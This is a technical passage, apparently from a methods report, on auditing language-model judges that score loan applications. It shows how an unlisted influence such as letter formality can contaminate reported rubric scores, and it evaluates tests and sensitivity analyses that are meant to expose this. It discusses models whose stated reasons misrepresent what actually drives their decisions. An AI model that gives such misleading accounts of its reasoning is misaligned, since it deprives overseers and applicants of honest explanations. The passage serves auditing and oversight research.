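A high completeness figure also calls for some caution. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that fitting the actual data is weak evidence for a theory that could fit almost any pattern of behaviour. The same applies to a schema with dozens of vague fields and a very flexible formula for combining them.

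A low figure, on the other hand, may have nothing to do with a missing reason. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that a poor model may need a better formula for the variables it has, but once it is close to the best accuracy those variables allow, only new variables will help. The auditor should therefore fit a flexible formula to the reference scores before concluding that a reason is missing.

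### Naming an influence nobody has suspected

If the whole application predicts decisions better than the reference scores do, the auditor knows that something else matters but not what it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, faced the same problem with human judges. The judges decided whether to jail defendants before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a decision that by law should depend on the defendants' risk.

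The researchers trained one model to predict these decisions from the defendant's charge, criminal record, age and gender, and another to predict them from the police photograph alone. They tested both on 9,604 cases not used for training. The two predictions combined had an AUC of 0.780, and the photograph alone reached 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so they divide the photograph's gain over guessing (0.125) by the combined gain (0.280) and calculate its share of the predictive signal as 44.6%. Measured by R², the share is 27.3% (0.03 out of 0.11).

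Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. The quarter of defendants with the highest risk of detention, as predicted from their photographs, were jailed at a rate 20.4 percentage points above that of the quarter with the lowest. The rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

These shares describe the photograph alone, including what it shows about a person's gender and rough age, which are already in the record. To measure what the photograph adds, an auditor should instead train her model to predict the part of each decision that the reference scores don't explain.

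Ludwig and Mullainathan could explain only 22.3% of the variation in the photograph model's predictions using known features of faces, including race, skin colour, attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom judges would jail. To find out what else the model had detected, they used software to alter synthetic photographs so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as much as possible while little else changed. They showed the resulting pairs to people recruited online and paid them for correctly guessing which face had the higher predicted chance. Accuracy rose to nearly 70% with practice, and many participants said they had learned to look at how well groomed the person was.

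The researchers then produced new pairs in which both faces were equally well groomed, and a second feature emerged, a heavy or wide face. Other people rated the real photographs for both features. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants at a rate 5.5 percentage points higher than the most well-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter at a rate 7 points higher than the most heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern.

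Ludwig and Mullainathan left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, to guard against a coincidental finding. The main results held in those cases, but they do not prove that grooming affects judges, who may have reacted to something else they saw in court.

An auditor could adapt the procedure to loan letters by rewriting them to raise or lower the predicted residual and asking readers what changed. The published work concerns faces, so this use is a proposal. Unlike Arcuschin and colleagues' search, the procedure takes its hypotheses from the decisions, so it could find an influence that nobody would think relevant.

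### Randomising a suspected influence

Once the auditor suspects formality, she can write formal and informal versions of the letters, assign the versions at random, and run the model on them. Formality is then uncorrelated with repayment ability, so a regression on the accurate field gives the correct weight of 2.

The auditor should compare the decisions, the reported scores, and the weights between versions. In the accurate-field model, each unit of formality raises the decision by 1 and does not change the reported score. In the contaminated model, it raises the decision by 1 and the reported score by 0.5, so she can calculate the absorbed share. In the shifting-weight model, formality may change neither the average decision nor the average reported score, but separate regressions give a weight of 2.5 for formal letters and 1.5 for informal ones.

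Hoffmann and colleagues, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, provide a good example of this design. They wrote 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and education. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired every profile with each of 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 pairs. In this arrangement, called a full factorial design, no attribute correlates with any other, so the effect of one can't be mistaken for the effect of another.

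Having too little experience lowered a freelancer's rating by 2.25 points, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. On average, a woman's name changed the rating by only 0.002 points and an Arabic name by 0.001. Neither difference was statistically significant, so an auditor who checked only these averages would have found no influence from names.

But the weights did depend on names. Lack of experience lowered scores by 0.071 points less for freelancers with Arabic names than for European men, while having no projects or badge lowered them by 0.068 points more. For women, the model penalised low daily rates more heavily and high ones less. These shifting weights partly cancel out in the average, like the effect of formality in the loan model.

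They are also very small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 1.3. With so many ratings, trivial differences can be statistically significant, and the estimates of uncertainty are based on only 16 project descriptions. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to look for shifting weights than as evidence that such shifts matter much in hiring.

The researchers asked for an overall rating and a brief explanation but not for separate scores on skills or experience, so they could not have detected whether an unlisted reason had changed one of those scores. Roy and colleagues had a rubric, but their tests of names looked at overall scores and shortlisting. They gave each résumé 80 different names and found no significant average effect of surnames that signal caste. Repeating those name swaps with the rubric would show whether names change which qualifications a model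 reports.

Rewriting a letter to change its formality can change other things too, so an auditor who makes only one version cannot tell which change affected the score. *Compared to What?* (2026) calls such an intervention ill-defined, because "make the letter formal" could produce many letters with different effects. It recommends specifying the change more precisely, trying several versions to see whether the effect is stable, or working out when an average across versions is meaningful. The auditor could also make rewrites that leave formality unchanged, to see how much rewording alone changes the scores.

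### When an honest score moves too

A reported score that rises with formality may still be an honest estimate of repayment ability. Suppose an application contains only a letter, with no direct evidence of repayment ability. The correlation between formality and repayment ability is 0.5, so the best estimate of repayment ability rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of formality. A contaminated score would rise by the same amount, so the auditor couldn't tell the two apart.

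Survey researchers have the same difficulty. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied experiments that change one detail of an imaginary scenario to measure the effect of that detail. The inference works only if the versions are information equivalent, meaning that the change does not alter what readers believe about the background of the scenario. In symbols, the condition is

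B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

where Z is the version a person reads and B is that person's background beliefs. It often fails, because people sensibly use one fact to infer others.

To demonstrate this, the researchers asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons. They randomly told each respondent that the country was or was not a democracy, then asked about ten background facts from ten years earlier, such as its wealth, region, religion and trade with the United States. Respondents' beliefs about all ten differed significantly between the two versions. A difference in support for attacking the country might therefore have come from beliefs about its wealth or location rather than its form of government.

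Language models make similar inferences. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 products. When they raised a product's price, the model also gave higher estimates of competing products' prices and of what the shopper had paid last time. The simulated shopper's willingness to buy first rose with price and then fell, whereas about a thousand human participants became steadily less willing to buy as prices rose.

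Better evidence about c removes the ambiguity. Suppose the application contains a financial record that measures c with random error of variance τ². If everything follows bell curves, an honest estimate that uses both the record and the letter moves by

0.5τ² / (0.75 + τ²)

for each unit of formality. The 0.75 is the variance in repayment ability that remains when only formality is known.

| Error variance of the financial record | Movement of an honest score per unit of formality |
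|---|---|
| No record | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 (c fully visible) | 0 |

In the last row, the letter adds no information about repayment ability, so an honest score doesn't change. The contaminated score, c + 0.5u, still changes by 0.5. The auditor should therefore randomise formality in applications whose financial records clearly establish repayment ability. If she repeats the test with vaguer records, she can also see how much the model infers about repayment ability from style. She may object to that inference, especially if the clue is a name that suggests the applicant's race, but it is a different fault from adding half a point for style when the records already establish repayment ability.

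Making c visible has risks. If the auditor prints the applicant's exact repayment score in the application, the model may copy it into the field, even though it would give credit for formality when reading ordinary records. She should instead supply complete evidence and let the model work out the score. Added information can also change how a decision is made. When Gui and Toubia gave the model the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, a far cruder rule than people use. Dafoe and colleagues found that extra details mainly fixed beliefs about those details and closely related facts. For example, stating a country's trade and alliances still left different beliefs about its wealth, religion and region.

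Their solution is to give the changed detail an accidental cause. In one version of the scenario, a gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president died and the army took over, or he survived and the country stayed democratic. Since chance decided which happened, the form of government revealed much less about the country's background, and most of the differences in belief shrank. In an experiment about subsidised childcare, though, a lottery reduced the differences but did not remove them, perhaps because winners assumed there were more places.

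A loan audit could use this idea by telling the model that randomly assigned clerks write up each applicant's spoken request. The formality of the writing would then carry no information about the applicant, so an honest score should not change with it, even without a financial record. Nobody appears to have tested contaminated scores this way, and the statement might suppress the contamination by telling the model that style is irrelevant. Gui and Toubia found that telling models about the random prices made the models' predictions of human purchases more accurate, by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. But they wanted to predict people's behaviour, whereas an auditor wants to know how the system behaves without such a statement.

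An auditor who can't randomise can still check whether honest inference could explain the whole effect. Ludwig and Mullainathan did this for defendants' photographs. A one-unit increase in the photograph model's prediction raised the detention rate by 0.696, and a one-unit increase in predicted rearrest risk raised it by 0.610. If judges used faces only as clues to risk, a one-unit increase in the photograph prediction should have gone with a 1.14-unit increase in rearrests (0.696 ÷ 0.610). The actual increase was 0.61, so risk could explain only about half of the effect. The researchers call their conclusion tentative because only released defendants can be rearrested and police may share the judges' biases.

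### Replacing the reported scores

The auditor can also replace the reported scores with reference scores and rerun the decision. Researchers on concept models calculate the intervention score this way. In the contaminated model, the decision changes from 2c + u to 2c, so each applicant loses exactly what the letter had added. The applicants whose decisions fall most are those with the most formal letters, so the auditor can identify an influence they had not suspected.

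Replacing the reported scores with the reference scores changes nothing in the accurate-field and shifting-weight models, because their reported scores were already correct. It would also change nothing if the model decided first and filled in the field afterwards. To separate these cases, the auditor needs to compare the two sets of scores before making the replacement. If the scores differ and the replacement has no effect, the model does not use the field.

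*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on language models. In its tasks, a fixed rule turns a list of intermediate answers into a decision. In one task, for example, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and adds up the points. The researchers corrected wrong entries or made right ones wrong, then asked the model to finish the task. They measured how often the model's decision followed from its own entries, and how often its decisions followed from the list both before and after the edit. Averaged across 12 open models, the second rate was roughly 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of the four tasks.

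That gap exaggerates the problem, because a model has to succeed twice to count as consistent after the edit. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, followed its own entries in 83% of chemistry cases and the edited entries also in 83%, yet its gap was 13 points. Independent errors alone would produce a gap of about 14 points. On a program-tracing task, though, the same model fell from 74% to 17%. It could evidently work out the answer from the program itself and ignored the edited trace. A model that can see the whole loan application could ignore a replaced score in the same way.

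The models were also more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct entry than one that corrected a mistake. This is a problem for the test because replacing a contaminated score is a correction. Telling models to trust the edited entries helped in some cases and made others worse. Having the model pass its entries to a program that calculated the decision worked best, reducing the gap to below 3 points in most cases. This guarantees that the decision follows from the entries the model passes on, but not that those entries are accurate, so a contaminated score would still enter the calculation.

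### Adding a field for the suspect

When a form has no scale for an impression, people sometimes report it on another scale, which taste researchers call halo dumping. *The scent of attraction and the smell of success* describes how people who can rate a drink only for fruitiness may use that scale to report sweetness. When researchers added a sweetness scale, sweetness no longer affected the fruitiness ratings. *Effects of Visual Priming on Taste-Odor Interaction* also warns that people may notice differences they can't express with a short list of attributes.

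An auditor could test a language model for the same behavior by adding a field for formality. If the contaminated model had been using repayment ability as a substitute for formality, its repayment score should fall from c + 0.5u to c, and the new field should contain u. An open field labelled "other" could catch reasons the auditor had not thought of, although the model might fill it with generalities. Both fields are proposals for language models.

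The existing score may still be contaminated even if it doesn't change when the new field is added. A judge that mistakes a formal style for evidence of repayment ability will keep counting style toward repayment ability, even when style has its own field. The test therefore detects dumping, where a judge puts an unlisted reason into a listed score because it has no field of its own, but it doesn't detect this kind of mistake.

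The new field may also help with the accurate-field model, because it gives the auditor a measure of formality for her regression. But asking about formality could make the model attend more to it. She should check whether the decisions change along with the scores, and compare the result with the effect of adding an unrelated field of similar length.

### Adding a field that should not matter

The last test is to add a field that cannot be a reason for the decision and check whether the model's score for it predicts the decision. A good choice is a quality that is the same for every applicant but vague enough to leave room for judgement, such as "completeness of the form" when every applicant has filled in every box. The reference score is constant, so any systematic variation in the reported score must come from something other than completeness.

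Mahinpei and colleagues did something similar in a digit experiment with a concept model. The model's scores for two digits missing from the data still carried information about the task. Applying the idea to language models remains a proposal.

Suppose the new field, form completeness, has a score of 0.3u. In the accurate-field model, a regression of the decision on both fields fits perfectly and gives form completeness a weight of 3.33, so an irrelevant field looks like the most important reason. In the contaminated model, the reported repayment score already predicts every decision, so form completeness gets a weight of zero. To see the effect, the auditor has to use reference scores for repayment ability.

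The auditor also needs the reference scores because a model may give applicants with good finances higher scores on everything, including completeness of the form. The new score would then predict decisions even if the model used no unlisted reason. When the regression includes the reference score for repayment ability, only the part of the new score that repayment ability doesn't account for can add to the prediction.

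A positive result shows that a vague field can absorb an unlisted influence, but not that the lender's real field does. A negative result doesn't clear the real field, because a model might treat form completeness carefully and still confuse formality with repayment ability, which are easier to mix up.

### Results for the three loan models

The table assumes that the reference scores are exact. For the tests that add a field, it also assumes that the model scores formality separately when asked and that formality affects the irrelevant field.

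| Test | Misattributed weight | Contaminated score | Shifting weight | Use on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the residual | 11% unexplained | Misses it | 6% unexplained, with a spread that grows away from the average | Yes |
| Predict from the whole input | Reference scores 89% complete | Reported scores 100% complete, reference scores 89% | Reference scores 94% complete | Proposal |
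| Randomise formality, with c visible | Decision moves by 1, score stays still | Decision moves by 1, score by 0.5 | Weight is 2.5 or 1.5 | Yes, mainly for decisions and weights |
| Replace the scores | No change | Decision loses u | No change | Yes, in a related form |
| Add a formality field | Estimated weight falls from 2.5 to 2 | Score falls to c if the model was dumping | Found only by multiplying the two fields | Proposal |
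| Add an irrelevant field | New field predicts decisions | New field predicts decisions once c is in the regression | Found only by multiplying the two fields | Proposal |

An auditor with access only to the lender's records can do little more than inspect the residual, and the contaminated model looks better than the accurate one on that test. If she can run only one experiment on the model, the best choice is to randomise formality with complete financial records, because this distinguishes all three models, but she has to suspect formality beforehand to choose it.

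## How can an auditor bound the influence of reasons nobody has named?

An auditor with no specific missing reason in mind can still ask how strong an unnamed influence would have to be to overturn her conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. Jung and colleagues used a version of it to test whether a hidden sign of danger could explain the disparities in police frisks. The result is a threshold, and the auditor has to judge whether anything that strong could be missing from the list.

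The omitted variable formula, γδ, is awkward for this purpose. Both factors depend on the units of the missing variable, and "everything the schema leaves out" has no natural units. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the formula so that the units drop out:

|bias| = SE × √df × √( R²(Y,Z) × R²(D,Z) / (1 − R²(D,Z)) )

Y is the decision, D is the listed score whose weight the auditor has estimated, and Z is whatever reasons are missing from the list. SE is the standard error of the weight, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of decisions minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. Ordinary regression software prints both SE and df.

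The other two quantities are partial R²s. A regression on every listed score leaves some of the variance in the decision unexplained, and R²(Y,Z) is the share of that remainder that Z would explain. If the listed scores explain 60% of the variance and adding Z would raise this to 70%, Z would explain 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points, so R²(Y,Z) is 0.25. Similarly, the other listed scores leave some of the variance in D unexplained, and R²(D,Z) is the share of that remainder that Z would explain.

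The formula gives the right answer for the loan model with the accurate field. Formality explains everything that repayment ability leaves unexplained, so R²(Y,Z) is 1. The correlation between formality and repayment ability is 0.5, so R²(D,Z) is 0.25. SE × √df is the leftover standard deviation of the decision divided by that of the listed score, and this ratio is √0.75, or 0.87. The bias is therefore 0.87 × √(0.25/0.75) = 0.5, as before.

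### The robustness value

Suppose an auditor regresses a judge's overall grades on its sub-scores, and the weight on accuracy is ten times its standard error (t = 10) with 400 degrees of freedom. Suppose also that an unlisted quality explains 10% of the variance in overall grades that the sub-scores leave unexplained, and 10% of the variance in accuracy scores that the other sub-scores leave unexplained. The bias would be 20 × √(0.1 × 0.1 / 0.9), or about 2.1 standard errors. If the bias had inflated the weight, correcting it would lower the weight from 10 to about 7.9 standard errors.

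Cinelli and Hazlett summarise such calculations in a single number, the robustness value. It is the share of both leftover variances that an omitted variable must explain to reduce the weight to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

Here f is 10/20 = 0.5, and the robustness value is 0.39. An omitted quality that explains less than 39% of each variance cannot account for the whole weight. The threshold for making the weight statistically insignificant at the 5% level is lower, at 33%.

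Collecting more data doesn't make a weight more robust, because t and √df grow together. A t-value of 10 with 40,000 degrees of freedom gives a robustness value of only 0.05. The estimate is very precise, but the weight is small and a weak omitted influence could produce all of it.

The robustness value assumes that the omitted variable is equally strong in both places, but a harsher assumption is usually more realistic for an AI system. In the social sciences, most of what a regression leaves unexplained is a mixture of countless causes and chance, so Cinelli and Hazlett treat a variable that explains all of it as an extreme scenario. But if a model gives the same answer when the auditor runs it again, and a more flexible formula fits no better, only unlisted considerations can account for the residual. Z can stand for all of them together, and the formula then gives an upper limit on the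 bias. Because together they explain the whole residual, the auditor should set R²(Y,Z) to 1. For the judge with t = 10, the omitted qualities would then need to explain only 20% of the leftover variance in the accuracy score, rather than 39%.

The auditor also has to choose which change in the weight would matter. The robustness value for repayment ability in the loan model is 0.90, so almost nothing could make repayment ability irrelevant to the decision. Yet its estimated weight is 2.5, a quarter above the true weight of 2. To check whether the true weight could be as low as 2, she needs the threshold for a 20% reduction, which is 0.43, or 0.25 if formality explains the entire residual.

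### Comparing the unknown with the known

A threshold of 0.39 is of little use until someone judges whether an omitted influence could be that strong. Researchers usually do this by benchmarking, which compares the missing variable with one they have measured.

Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate the method with a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan. People injured in attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. The researchers argue that, within a village, the attackers had little information except gender for choosing victims, because the bombing was crude and militias singled out women for sexual violence. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain at most about 12% of the leftover variance in attitudes and 1% of the leftover variance in injury. It would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size,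 and a variable three times as strong would reduce it to 32%.

Suppose a listed field explains 20% of the variance in D. An omitted variable that is equally strong and unrelated to that field also explains 20% of the original variance. But once the regression includes the listed field, only 80% of the variance is left, so the omitted variable explains 20/80, or 25%, of the remainder. Many researchers use the 20% figure instead. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, the guide to their software, that this informal method can greatly understate the bias. The formal method corrects the 20% to 25% for D and makes a more complicated correction for Y.

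Basu (2023), in *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias*, explains that the formal version works only if the omitted variable is uncorrelated with the listed ones, or if the researcher considers only the part of it that the listed ones don't predict. Formality correlates with repayment ability and probably with length of employment, so the auditor would have to judge the strength of the part of formality that the other fields don't predict, which is hard to picture even for a variable she can name. Basu also finds that comparing total rather than partial R²s can change the conclusion, and was the more cautious choice in his examples.

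Even a perfect comparison with measured variables doesn't by itself bound the influence of an omitted one. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks provide a bound only if the researcher assumes the omitted variable is effectively interchangeable with the measured ones. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also cautions that benchmarking cannot rule out an omitted cause.

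This assumption is especially doubtful for a schema. A designer lists the considerations that ought to matter, so some influences on the model may be missing because nobody would defend them. An auditor also knows less about how a language model processes a letter than the Darfur researchers knew about how the attacks happened. She might do better to benchmark against unlisted influences that randomised tests have already found, such as the effect of formal wording on Gemma's loan decisions. This proposal resembles a procedure in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), which compares possible bias after a policy's start with the bias visible in data from before it.

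### The dispute over Oster's delta

Economists more often use a different benchmark, Oster's delta. They usually interpret it as how strongly D is related to the omitted variables, divided by how strongly it is related to the measured ones. They report the delta that would make the weight zero, and treat a result as robust if that delta exceeds 1. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) counted 19 papers discussing Oster's delta in the top five economics journals in 2024 and 2025, 12 of which calculated results with it.

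The first problem is that making a weight exactly zero can be much harder than reversing its sign, as Masten and Poirier (2023) point out in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*. In one example, from data on social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, a delta of 0.586 is enough for a negative weight to fit the data. The weight reaches zero only at a delta of −32, so the result looks extremely robust if an auditor checks only for zero.

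This is possible because delta is a ratio, and a single value can be consistent with as many as three different weights. As delta changes, the weight can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. Masten and Poirier prove that the delta needed to reverse the sign is never above 1, so by the usual standard no result is robust to a change of sign unless the researcher also limits how large the bias can be. An auditor would care whether the true weight is zero or reversed, since a report that a lender rewards repayment ability is much more misleading if the lender penalises it than if the lender ignores it. Cinelli and Hazlett's thresholds don't have this defect, because the largest possible bias grows smoothly with the assumed strength of the omitted variable.

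The second problem is that 1 may not be the right cut-off. Diegert and colleagues imagine measuring a random half of a collection of variables. The measured and unmeasured halves should then be about equally important, so a sensible index of their relative importance should settle near 1 as the collection grows. It should also fall below 1 if more than half are measured and rise above 1 if fewer are. They prove that Oster's delta can settle on any number, even with an equal split, and doesn't reliably move in the right direction when the split changes.

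The problem arises when the omitted variables correlate with the measured ones. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), notes that several popular methods assume no such correlation, an assumption many researchers consider implausible. Cinelli and Hazlett's measures pass both tests, as does one that Diegert and colleagues developed.

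Their test shows which measure behaves sensibly, but not what value an auditor should assume. They describe the random draw as a benchmark that may not match how researchers collect data, and nobody chooses a schema's fields at random. Still, an auditor has good reason to prefer the partial R² method to delta.

### Flexible models and shifting weights

A weighted sum is often a poor description of how a model decides. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the method to regressions that machine learning fits, where the relationships can take almost any shape. Their formula is

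bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y measures how much the omitted variable would improve predictions of the outcome. In the simplest case, C_D does the same for D, and S is the leftover standard deviation of the outcome divided by the leftover standard deviation of D. These three correspond to the parts of Cinelli and Hazlett's formula. The new factor, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two predictions.

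One of their examples shows why ρ matters. Let U be an omitted variable that follows a bell curve around zero, let D be the square of U, and let Y depend on both. U then determines D completely and explains all the variation in Y that D doesn't. Yet leaving U out causes no bias, because U is equally likely to be positive or negative at any given value of D, so its effects on Y cancel. A researcher who doesn't want to guess ρ or the outcome's partial R² can set both to their maximum of 1. The bound then depends on a single judgement about D.

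For the loan model with the shifting weight, y = (2 + 0.5u)c, formality is unrelated to repayment ability, so the possible bias is zero and the average weight of 2 is correct. But the bound doesn't limit how far any one applicant's weight can be from that average. To bound that spread, an auditor has to look at the residual, as in the earlier tests.

### Omitted variables in tests of language models

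Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, though not yet to their stated reasons. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) wanted to predict how well a model will perform on new, unlabelled texts. The standard approach gives more weight to the labelled texts that most resemble the new ones. But software compares numerical summaries of the texts, and two collections can differ in ways that the summaries omit. They can also differ in ways that can't be seen in the texts at all, such as who wrote them.

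The researchers adapted Chernozhukov and colleagues' formula to this problem:

worst-case error = adjusted error + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

σ measures how badly the summaries predict the model's errors, and ν grows as the two collections become less alike. The auditor has to assume values for the other three. If labels for the new texts do exist, she can instead raise the assumed strength until the worst case matches the real error, and so estimate how much the omitted variables matter.

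They tried this with GPT-4.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems and two altered versions of it. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning the problems required. The standard adjustment was too optimistic for both. The omitted variables had a much greater estimated strength in the version with new reasoning. For that version, the estimate was lowest when GPT-4.1 itself supplied the summaries, apparently because older and simpler models could hardly tell the altered problems from the originals.

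These estimates attribute the whole gap between predicted and real performance to omitted variables, although a badly fitted adjustment would also produce a gap. One simple summary gave a large negative estimate of ν², even though ν² is an average of squares and can't be negative. The comparison between the two versions is more believable than the exact figures.

The researchers also trained models to do well in the worst case. When they created the labels from ten features and hid some of them, they knew how strong the omitted variables were, and the benefit of this training grew with that strength. With real data they had to guess the strength. Assuming some omission helped, but assuming too much made the models worse. The best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so a bound that works for one task can be badly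 wrong for another.

Lin and colleagues got their benchmarks by comparing a poor summary with a richer one, or by deleting features. An auditor could likewise delete a listed criterion from a schema and see how the weights on the others change. But Lin and colleagues study information that a summary leaves out, and their method doesn't test whether a named score has absorbed that information.

### Turning the residual into a guarantee

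In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) offer a guarantee about a judge's bias that holds even for some biases nobody has identified. This seems to solve the auditor's problem, and they mention assessing a candidate's suitability for a loan as a possible use.

The method first measures how much a judge's scores move when something irrelevant changes. To test formatting, for example, another model rewrites each answer in a different style with the same meaning, and the judge scores it again. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. This guarantees that a change of the kind tested has only a small probability, δ, of moving the scores by more than a chosen tolerance, τ. On Arena-Hard Auto, with four older judges, a τ of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, the new scores correlated 61% to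 99% with the original rankings.

The high correlations are less reassuring than they seem. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, so the guarantee comes from shrinking the scores, not from adding noise. If the lender divided its scores by ten, y = 2c + u would become 0.2c + 0.1u. An extra unit of formality would move the score by 0.1 instead of 1, which might be within the tolerance. But every applicant would keep the same rank, and formality would still count half as much as repayment ability. The guarantee is useful when someone treats the size of a score, or of a small difference between scores, as meaningful, but it doesn't protect an applicant whose loan depends on her rank.

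To cover influences outside the rubric, the researchers use schematic adherence, the R² from regressing a judge's verdicts on its own criterion scores. They convert it into

schematic sensitivity = √(1 − R²)

Sensitivity is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek. The researchers describe sensitivity as the share of variance that comes from outside the rubric, but that share is 1 − R². More importantly, the theorem is about how far scores move when someone changes an answer, and the sensitivities come from a regression on unchanged answers, which can't show that.

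### Why contaminated scores pass

Schematic sensitivity and the robustness value can both be calculated for the loan models. In each row below, the decision follows the same rule, y = 2c + u, and only the amount of formality in the reported score differs:

| Formality in the reported score (λ) | Absorbed share | Robustness value of the listed score | Schematic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.33 |
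| 0.25 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

The report looks safer on both measures as the field absorbs more of formality's influence. In the bottom row, the reported score predicts every decision, so the standard error is zero. The formula then gives a bias of zero, however strong the auditor assumes the omitted variables to be. Chernozhukov and colleagues' bound is also zero, because S contains the outcome's leftover standard deviation, which is zero here.

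These calculations are correct, but sensitivity analysis tests whether a score has the right weight, not whether contamination has changed what the score measures.

Bias-bounded evaluation replaces a schematic sensitivity of zero with 0.001, which makes no practical difference. Its formatting test is more useful here because it changes the answer and records the verdict. If rewriting made a letter more formal, the contaminated model's decision would change, and the test would detect an influence that the regression missed. But it wouldn't show which listed score had absorbed that influence.

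The researchers combine three sensitivities by taking their root mean square, which can understate the influence measured by the formatting test. If formatting has a sensitivity of 0.3 and the other two are close to zero, the combined figure is only about 0.17. A judge that absorbs the influence of formatting therefore gets a lower figure than one that leaves the same influence in the residual. The paper also describes a more cautious option, which is to use the largest of the three sensitivities, here 0.3.

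Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers unknown biases only if these are no larger than the measured ones, and that it can mislead if the measurements miss a larger one. Contamination can cause the measurements to miss a larger bias.

### What a sample of reference scores adds

The auditor can restore the missing residual by measuring repayment ability herself for a sample of applications. R² then falls from 1 to 0.89 in the contaminated model, as in the earlier test. The gap of 0.11 understates formality's full share of the decisions, which is 1/7, or 0.14, because it leaves out the quarter of formality's variance that repayment ability predicts.

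The understatement grows as the correlation between the two rises. With a correlation of 0.9, the gap would be 0.02, although each unit of formality would still add one point to the decision.

The correction below is a derivation from the loan model, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real system. Let w be everything that unlisted considerations contribute to the decision, whether directly or through a listed score. Let p be the share of the variance in w that the listed considerations predict. The regression on reference scores leaves only the fraction 1 − p of that variance in the residual, so

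unlisted share = (1 − R²) / (1 − p)

where R² comes from the reference scores. The auditor doesn't know p, but she can see how her conclusion depends on it:

| Share of the unlisted influence that listed considerations predict (p) | Unlisted share of the variance in decisions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 (the true value) | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 |

The first row is a minimum that holds whatever the unlisted considerations are. To choose a plausible maximum, she could score the letters in her sample for formality, length and spelling, and see how well the listed considerations predict each score. This is benchmarking again and has the same weakness, because the listed considerations may predict an unnamed influence better than they predict any of these scores.

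The formula assumes that the decision is a weighted sum of the listed considerations plus w. It also assumes that chance plays no part, or that the auditor has averaged it out over repeated runs. If the quantities follow bell curves, 400 applications would be enough to estimate the gap of 0.11 with a margin of error of about 0.02.

The auditor can do better if the reported and reference scores use the same scale, as they would for a yes-or-no criterion or a count of missed payments. She can then subtract the reference score from the reported score to find the contamination in each application. In the loan example, the difference is 0.5u, which the model doubles, so she recovers formality's entire influence, including the part that repayment ability predicts. She gets the right share, 0.14, without guessing p.

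This doesn't work if the scales differ. A regression of the reported score on repayment ability has a slope of 1.25, and the auditor can't tell whether the extra 0.25 is contamination or a different unit of measurement. She then has to use the formula with p again.

Random errors in the reference scores can still be mistaken for contamination, as they were in the completeness test. An auditor can avoid this by using two independent reference scores for each application, provided the scales match. The auditor subtracts each reference score from the reported score and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. The random errors are unrelated, so they don't affect the covariance, which equals the variance of the contamination, 0.25.

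A second reference score doesn't help if both raters make the same mistake as the model. Suppose each rater also gives a fifth of a point for every unit of formality. The differences would then contain only 0.3u, and the auditor would find about a third of the variance that formality contributes. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked errors in assertive answers, so they would have been poor raters for this purpose. The raters should therefore work from evidence that leaves out the letter, such as bank records.
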